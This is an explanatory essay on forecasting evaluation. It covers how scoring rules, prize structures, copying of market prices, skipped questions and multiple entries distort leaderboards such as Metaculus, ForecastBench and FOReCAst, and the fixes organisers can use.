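An organiser can make a question's weight depend on its outcome without noticing. For example, percentage error is undefined when the answer is zero, so an organiser may drop those questions, which gives them a weight of zero. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by giving zero no probability, even if she thinks it is the most likely answer. As with transformations of the scale, the organiser can avoid the problem by choosing the weights before anyone knows the outcome.

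### Scoring only the extremes

The forecaster's dilemma, described earlier for record heat, follows from the same rule. Scoring only the extreme cases gives them a weight of 1 and all others 0, so the forecaster's best report is what she would believe if she already knew the extreme event was coming.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates the effect with 10,000 simulated cases. Each case had a random signal and an outcome drawn from a bell curve centred on that signal. A perfect forecaster saw the signal and reported that curve. An unconditional forecaster ignored the signal and reported the long-run distribution of outcomes. An "extremist" saw the signal but added 2.5 to it, although the outcomes had a standard deviation of only 1. The researchers scored all the cases, then only those with an outcome above 1.64, a level that outcomes exceed 5 percent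 of the time.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases (lower is better) | CRPS, extremes only | Log score, all cases (higher is better) | Log score, extremes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | −1.22 | −2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | −1.42 | −3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | −5.90 | −1.88 |

The extremist ranks last by a wide margin when all cases are scored, but first when only the extreme outcomes are. The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the signal determined the outcome almost completely, the perfect forecaster ranked first on the extremes as well as overall, because she had predicted them.

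Public debate often works like the restricted scores, judging forecasters only after a disaster has happened. After an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. Forecasters don't face trial for warning of earthquakes that never come. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. If the manager checks the sales forecasts only for such days, the forecasts will look too low even if they are perfectly calibrated.

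Organisers can safely group cases by the forecast instead. For example, they can check how often extremes followed when a forecaster gave them a 30 percent chance, because this check doesn't penalise calibrated forecasters.

The threshold-weighted CRPS, the fix described earlier, ranked the perfect forecaster first again (0.018, against 0.019 for the unconditional forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist). The censored likelihood score fixes the log score. If the outcome is above the threshold, the forecaster's score is the logarithm of her density there. If it is below, her score is the logarithm of the total probability she gave to outcomes below the threshold. She is therefore penalized for false alarms, and the score ignores only how she spread her probability below the threshold. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* extends this method to other proper scores.

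Proper weighted scores may still be a poor way to find the better forecaster. Lerch and colleagues compared a true distribution with a rival that had heavier tails, and counted how often a statistical test identified the true one. When the threshold was far out in the tail, the test identified it much more often using the ordinary log score on all cases than using the weighted scores. This setup favoured the log score, as Wheatcroft's football simulations did, because one forecaster was exactly right. An organiser who cares about extremes should at least report the score on all cases as well.

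### FOReCAst's confidence score

FOReCAst, a benchmark by Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) in *Introducing FORECAST*, combines several adaptations. Its 2,256 resolved Metaculus questions ask for a yes or no, a date or a quantity. For each, a model gives one answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

For yes-or-no questions, the benchmark compares the confidence with a target instead of the outcome. If the crowd's last forecast gave the correct answer a probability of P, the target is

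1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = log₂(2P)

The score is the squared difference between the confidence and the target, and lower is better. A crowd that was 50 percent sure gives a target of 0.50, one that was 90 percent sure gives 0.70, and one that was certain gives only 0.73. Suppose a forecaster thinks yes is 90 percent likely and expects the crowd to agree. The target will be 0.70 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no, so her best confidence is 0.64, the average of the two weighted by their probabilities. The published formula also doesn't depend on her answer, so she gets the same confidence score for saying no.

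The published results don't fully fit the formula. Llama 3.1 8B, which often produced malformed answers, has an average of 0.99. The formula could produce this average only if the crowd had been almost certain of the wrong answer on nearly every question, so the scoring program probably scores some answers by a different rule.

For dates and quantities, the benchmark turns the error into a number between 0 and 1:

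2 / (1 + e^(−0.05 · error)) − 1

A date that is 10 days off scores 0.24, one that is 100 days off scores 0.99, and one that is a year off scores 1.00. Since large errors all score about the same, the date with the most probability close to it gets the best expected score. Suppose a product has a 40 percent chance of shipping on 1 January, a 30 percent chance on 1 July and a 30 percent chance on the following 1 January. The median, 1 July, minimises the expected error in days, but its expected score of 0.70 is worse than the 0.60 for the first 1 January.

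The same formula applied to percentage error has the opposite fault, because it shrinks ordinary errors to almost nothing. It turns an error of 100 percent, which counts as 1, into 0.025. A program that always answered zero would therefore score 0.02 after rounding on questions with positive answers, as good as the best models. Yuan and colleagues interpret a score of 0.02 for Pythia-160M, a very small model, as a sign of strong point prediction.

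The model's confidence also sets the width of a bell curve around its answer. The standard deviation runs from 1 to 30 days for dates and from 1 to 20 for quantities, whatever the units. The curve is therefore too narrow to represent a rocket that might launch at any time in the next two years, or a budget that is uncertain by more than a few dozen dollars. The benchmark then compares this curve with a second one, centred on the true answer, whose width depends on the crowd's forecast. If the crowd-based target is 0.85, even a model with conclusive evidence of the exact date gets its best score by reporting a standard deviation of about 5 days, to match the second curve.

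The scores that compare the two curves never exceed 1.00 either, though by the printed formula a date that is a year off should score more than 300. The researchers probably compressed this score too. Any limit on a loss can reward false certainty. Suppose an answer will be 0 with a probability of 60 percent and 100 otherwise. An honest forecaster's CRPS, where lower is better, is 16 or 36 and averages 24, while a forecaster who claims to be certain of 0 averages 40. If the organiser caps the score at 30, the honest forecaster averages 21.6 and the falsely certain one averages 12.

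The models in the study, which range from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B, did not adjust their confidence to improve their scores, since the researchers calculated each confidence from the probabilities of the generated words. But because of the flaws, a better score doesn't necessarily indicate a better forecaster. Asking the models for a probability or a few percentiles and scoring these against the outcome would remove the flaws. The models' scores could then be compared with the crowd's.

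### Floors, caps and rejected forecasts

Metaculus adds 0.01 to the density of every numerical forecast, measured on a scale where a flat forecast over the question's range has a density of 1. This floor prevents scores of minus infinity, but it also changes the best report. If a forecaster believes the density is g(y) and reports f(y), her score is ln(f(y) + 0.01), and her best report is

f(y) = 1.01 · g(y) − 0.01, or zero if that is negative

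In effect, she subtracts in advance what the site will add. Suppose she is 99 percent sure that the answer lies in a certain tenth of the range and spreads the other 1 percent evenly over the rest. Her best report gives that tenth 99.89 percent. This raises her expected log score by 0.0025 over an honest report, so the distortion is negligible. The floor does more harm to measurement, because it hides differences between forecasters in the far tails. Someone who carelessly left out the tails gets much the same score as someone who had good reasons to consider them nearly impossible.

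The site also limits the density to about 35, so a forecaster must spread her probability over at least about a thirty-fifth of the range. For a petrol price with a range of $2 to $6, that is about 11 cents, and a bot that knows the price to within 1 cent can score no better than one that knows it to within 11. The organiser's choice of range therefore determines how much precision the score can reward. The limit stops a very confident forecaster from reporting everything she knows, but it doesn't reward exaggeration as a cap on the loss does.

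Metaculus rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range, which distorts results more. Such forecasts typically come from a bot that ignores the limits or confuses units. If Metaculus accepted one, the true value would get a density of about 0.01. If the other bots gave it 5, the difference in log scores would be −6.2. The limits Metaculus publishes for these questions imply that it multiplies such differences by 50, so the bot would lose about 311 points, more than sixteen times the average score per question of the bot that won the spring 2026 tournament. Because Metaculus rejects the forecast, the bot instead gets zero if it doesn't send another in time, the same score as for not forecasting.

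Readers therefore can't tell from the results whether a bot never makes such mistakes or makes them often. The organiser could replace each rejected forecast with a flat one, which would lose about 80 points in this example, and publish the number of rejected forecasts for each bot.

### Questions that resolve early

Some questions can resolve early in only one direction. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. A landing would resolve the question to yes immediately, but it can't resolve to no until 2030. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If the average stopped when the question resolved, forecasters could raise their expected scores by exaggerating the probability of a landing.

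Suppose a question runs for two months, and the event has a 20 percent chance of happening at the end of the first month and a 20 percent chance at the end of the second. The honest forecast in the first month is 40 percent. That forecast would make up the forecaster's whole score if the event happens early and half the score otherwise, so an early yes has a weight of 1 and every other result has a weight of ½. The weighted chances are 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 for yes and 0.3 for no, so the best report in the first month is 50 percent. This follows the general rule, with a weight that depends on the outcome.

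Metaculus avoids the problem by giving a score of zero for the time between the resolution and the planned end. The first month then always has a weight of ½, and 40 percent is the best report. But correct forecasts can get surprisingly few points. On Metaculus's scale, where a 50 percent forecast gets zero, someone who says 80 percent throughout a year-long question would normally get 68 points if it resolves yes, but gets only about 14 if the event happens after 73 days. An organiser can also avoid the problem by scoring only the forecast that stands at a time fixed in advance, as Metaculus does in its bot tournaments.

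Benchmarks built from archives can have the same bias even if they score each question once. Suppose an organiser collects 100 questions about whether something will happen within five years, each with a 50 percent chance, and after the first year scores the ones that have resolved. If ten of the events have happened by then, the ten resolved questions all have the answer yes. A model that forecast 99 percent every time gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001, while a calibrated model that forecast 50 percent gets 0.25. The organiser can avoid this bias by including only questions whose planned end has passed, whether or not they resolved earlier.

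## How contest prizes, copying and selective answering distort leaderboards

A contest can give forecasters reasons to misreport even if every question has a proper score. A proper score rewards honesty in forecasters who want the best average score, but entrants usually want a prize or a high place.

### Why exaggeration wins prizes

Suppose eleven forecasters all believe that an event is 70 percent likely, and the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all say 70 percent, they tie, and each has a one in eleven chance of winning the prize in a random draw. If one of them says 75 percent instead, she wins alone whenever the event happens, which is 70 percent of the time. Her expected Brier score worsens only from 0.21 to 0.2125.

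Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 100 percent. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50 percent, and Alice forecasts 50 percent, Bob 90 and Charlie 10. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win even though she is the best forecaster.

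The problem also affects numerical forecasts. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider three forecasters who know that a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three give the mean, 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one says 0.49 while the others stay at 0.5, she wins nearly half the time, because she is closest whenever the number is below 0.495.

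Some entrants do this deliberately. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, whose model won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Large contests are unreliable even when everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) uses simulations to show that the winner of a large tournament may well not be among the most accurate forecasters, because there are many mediocre entrants and one of them is likely to be lucky.

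### Do more questions restore honesty?

Having many questions in a contest doesn't always remove the incentive to exaggerate, as Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. Organisers often assume that it does, because luck evens out. A forecaster who is far ahead has a reason to move her forecasts towards her rivals' instead, to protect her lead.

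Suppose a contest has 50 independent questions. One forecaster knows whether each event has a 40 or a 60 percent chance, and everyone else always says 50 percent. If she reports what she knows, she wins 77 percent of the time. If she hedges by moving halfway towards her rivals and reporting 45 or 55, she wins 84 percent of the time. Her average score is worse, but it takes more bad luck for her to fall behind. With 500 questions, she wins about 99 percent of the time if she is honest and over 99.9 percent if she hedges, so hedging still helps, but by less.

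Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will report roughly what they believe if both think they can win and neither can predict the other's forecasts well. These conditions may hold in a short contest between similar bots, but they don't hold in one with a clear favourite.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest must pick its winner partly at random if honesty is always to be strictly the best policy. Without randomness, a small change in a forecast often doesn't affect who wins, so a forecaster loses nothing by misreporting slightly.

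Their remedy is to hold a lottery for each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning a lottery is

1/n + (1/n) · (her score − the average score of the others)

The score must lie between 0 and 1, with higher scores better, such as 1 minus the Brier score. If three forecasters give an event chances of 80, 60 and 40 percent and it happens, their chances of winning the lottery are about 41, 35 and 25 percent. As with Metaculus's peer score, forecasters do best by reporting honestly because they can't affect the others' scores. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced the idea of comparing each score with the others' average. The peer score can't be turned into this kind of lottery because it uses the log score, which has no lower limit.

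The lottery needs far more questions to find the best forecaster. Among 100 entrants, a perfect forecaster wins each lottery only 2 percent of the time even if the other 99 are always certain and wrong, and each of the others wins just under 1 percent of the time. By Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, about 1,500 questions guarantee a 95 percent chance of picking someone whose expected Brier score is within 0.1 of the best, if everyone is honest and the highest score wins. The same guarantee with the lottery takes about 440,000 questions. Frongillo and colleagues propose another randomised method that needs far fewer questions than the lottery, but it only keeps forecasts close to honest.

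*WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that no meaningful competition is known to have used either method, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random. It proposes scoring each forecaster against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants instead of the outcome. Under this rule, a forecaster who said 6 percent still scores well when an event with a 5 percent chance happens.

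On data from two past contests, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions, the new score predicted forecasters' Brier scores on other questions better than their own past Brier scores did. But past data can't show whether people would be more honest under the new score. The proof that it rewards honesty applies only when forecasts are scored against the true probabilities, which no organiser knows. The method could also penalise a forecaster who knows something that the best other forecasters don't.

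### Playing for first place in M6

The M6 competition, which tested rank forecasts in financial markets, also had a prize for the best investment portfolios. The organisers ranked teams by their returns relative to the volatility of those returns. Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, worked out how a team with no skill at picking assets could maximise its chance of first place. About three quarters of the teams' positions were bets that prices would rise, so the best strategy was to start by betting mostly on falls. After that, the team should copy the others when ahead, to protect its lead, and bet against them when behind.

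In Staněk's simulations, this strategy won 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for a randomly chosen portfolio. Its average result was worse, at −6.8 against 3.0, because it also finished near the bottom far more often. A team skilled enough to earn almost double the market's risk-adjusted return won only 1.5 percent of the time.

The actual results fit this pattern. Teams with a below-median share of bets on rising prices took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarterly rankings and the overall one, and they were also overrepresented at the bottom. But a team that expected prices to fall would have submitted the same portfolio, so this doesn't show that these teams were playing for rank. This evidence also comes from the investment contest, not the forecasting one. The successful forecasting teams were overconfident, which would fit a race for first place, but ordinary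 misjudgment would explain it equally well.

### Metaculus's squared prize

Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the totals. Entrants with a negative total get nothing. Metaculus says that squaring encourages people to forecast every question and to forecast early, and it calls the method "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions.

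The average of a squared number equals the square of its average plus its variance. An entrant whose total score is squared therefore gains from both a high expected total and an unpredictable one. She can make her total less predictable by moving her forecasts away from her rivals'. This incentive weakens as the number of questions grows, because the square of her expected total grows much faster than the variance.

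The table shows how quickly this happens if a forecaster believes every event is 70 percent likely, all her rivals say 60 percent, and her own total hardly affects the sum of everyone's squared totals.

| Independent questions | Report with the highest expected prize | Gain over honest reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 20% |
| 300 | 72% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 70.5% | 0.4% |

This forecaster gains only about 2 points per question by being honest. The bot that won the spring 2026 tournament averaged 18.9 points in a contest of 297 questions, so exaggeration would have gained it almost nothing. Metaculus's claim is therefore right for strong forecasters in long tournaments, but not for an entrant who agrees with everyone else. Her honest total is zero and wins nothing, while random deviations from the crowd give her some chance of a prize.

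### One bet that counts many times

Related questions weaken the protection that a large number of questions provides. Suppose an organiser asks ten yes-or-no questions about next month's petrol price, with thresholds from $3.50 to $4.40. A bot that guesses a high price will do well on most of them if it is right and badly on most of them if the price turns out lower. If the ten questions always had the same answer and each forecaster gave all ten the same forecast, 1,000 questions in groups of ten would create the same incentive as 100 independent ones. In the table above, the best report would be 74 percent instead of 70.5. Real thresholds aren't exact copies, so the effect is smaller, but a single question asking for the whole distribution would avoid it.

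Related questions also help a forecaster who exaggerates to win a contest for first place. Suppose she thinks a party has a 50 percent chance in each of five close states, and her rivals honestly say 50 percent for each. If she says 90 percent for all five, she beats them whenever the party wins at least four, which happens 19 percent of the time if the results are independent. If a national swing has a 35 percent chance of giving the party all five, she wins at least 35 percent of the time. When the organiser asks for a joint forecast over all 32 combinations, she can make the same bet by putting most of her probability on the party winning every state.

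Metaculus reduces the weight of questions that are highly correlated with others in the same tournament, and displays the weights. If ten copies of a question each have a weight of one tenth, they count as one question. The organiser must choose the weights before the outcomes are known. For their own method, Srinivasan and colleagues suggest fitting a separate model to each group of related questions. Witkowski and colleagues' version with one lottery per question guarantees honesty only if forecasters treat the questions as unrelated. Another version works for related questions, but it never gives the best of 100 forecasters more than a 2 percent chance of winning.

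### Copying the market price

Copying a good forecast is compatible with a proper score, because someone who trusts the market and reports its price is being honest. But a leaderboard that shows her near the top may lead readers to mistake the market's accuracy for her own skill.

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants can see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts to find out which entrants had improved on that price. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entry's, then repeatedly drew random samples of the entry's questions to see how much the difference could vary by chance. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Cassi AI's system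 and the superforecasters' median came closest, and each would have passed the test if it had been the only entry.

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the comparison uses the market price on the due date, ten days later. The later price was more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 on questions where both are known. An entry that submitted the price it was shown could therefore count as worse than the market. Some entries may also have beaten the older price, although none was found to be better than the later one.

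A second calculation does use the price that entrants saw. A forecaster who submitted that price as their forecast would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index on 11 August 2026, matching or beating 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. The comparison does not test whether the results could be due to chance, and it assumes that the copier faces a typical set of questions.

ForecastBench's own baseline models scored much higher when they had the market price. Without it, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50 percent. With it, their median was 68.1, still below the score for submitting the price unchanged.

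None of this proves that particular entrants copied. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67 percent of its forecasts, but half of the market questions had prices within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, where independent forecasters would often agree. Most outside entrants also don't publish their prompts.

The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the due-date price is the right reference because entrants on this leaderboard have tools, which presumably let them look up current prices. It had already disclosed that the best models on market questions had access to the crowd's forecast. That supports its choice of reference but leaves open how much the leading systems add to the market. Dominus recommends drawing the copier's score as a line on the leaderboard, which would take the institute almost no effort. The line needs regular updating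 because the index drifts. The superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the later questions were harder for the market.

Other organisers limit copying directly. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions. On Foresight Arena, agents first submit a coded fingerprint of their forecasts and reveal the forecasts only after the deadline, so they can't copy each other. Copying the market price gains them nothing, because the benchmark rewards only improvements on it. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's results for Foresight Arena come from a simulation, so it isn't yet known how well the design works with real agents.

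### Skipped and missing questions

If a leaderboard ranks forecasters by their average score, they can benefit from answering fewer questions. Metaculus found this when it tried ranking its users by average peer score. The leaders had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When it required at least 30 answers, the leaders had answered between 30 and 40. It solved this by adding imaginary questions with a score of zero until everyone had at least 40. Someone who averages 30 points on 20 questions then gets 15.

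This removes most of the advantage of a short lucky run, but a skilled forecaster can still gain by skipping questions. If she averages 20 points over 40 questions and expects 10 on the next one, answering it will probably lower her average. Metaculus acknowledges that its leaderboard may discourage strategic users from answering such questions. Its tournaments add up the scores instead, so she gains by answering whenever she expects more than zero, but she can still skip questions on which she expects to do worse than other forecasters.

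ForecastBench requires models to answer at least 95 percent of the questions and replaces missing forecasts with 50 percent. Skipping a question therefore gives no expected advantage, because an honest forecast has an expected Brier score at least as good as a forecast of 50 percent. The equivalent default is an equal split between the options for multiple-choice questions and a flat distribution over the range for numerical questions.

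Replacing missing forecasts with a default such as 50 percent discourages skipping, but it measures accuracy poorly when answers are missing for technical reasons. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1,152 usable forecasts on the later set of questions, while the other models gave 1,501 or 1,502. Its Brier score was 0.189, compared with 0.186 for the older Sonnet 4.5. Replacing its missing forecasts with 50 percent would have raised its score to about 0.203 and made the newer model look much worse. The researchers instead compared the two models only on questions that both had answered, and found no significant difference. This is fairer, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the questions that Sonnet 4.6 failed to answer, so the safest approach is to report results from both methods.

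### Several entries from one team

A team can also improve its position by submitting several entries and drawing attention to the best one. Kaggle's basketball contest allowed each participant two entries. A participant aiming for first place could use them to bet on opposite results of a deciding game.

Even without opposite bets, the best of several entries looks better than it is. Dominus's margin of error for Cassi AI's system implies a standard error of about 0.009 in its Brier score relative to the market. If a team submitted ten equally good systems and their luck were independent, the best would look about 0.014 better than its true skill on average, compared with Cassi AI's measured lead over the market of 0.022. The effect would be smaller for similar systems that answer the same questions, because they have similar luck. This calculation isn't evidence that any team on ForecastBench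 benefited in this way.

Metaculus's squared prize also gives entrants a reason to run duplicate accounts. Two accounts with identical forecasts would each receive nearly the same share of the money as one account would alone, so their owner would earn almost twice as much. An organiser can prevent this by checking the identity of prize winners.

A benchmark organiser can ask each team to name its main entry before any questions resolve and to list all its other entries. The organiser can also test the leading systems again on new questions. Limiting the number of entries works only if the organiser knows who is behind them. Foresight Arena allows each agent one entry per round, but anyone with a cryptocurrency address can register, and one person can create many addresses.
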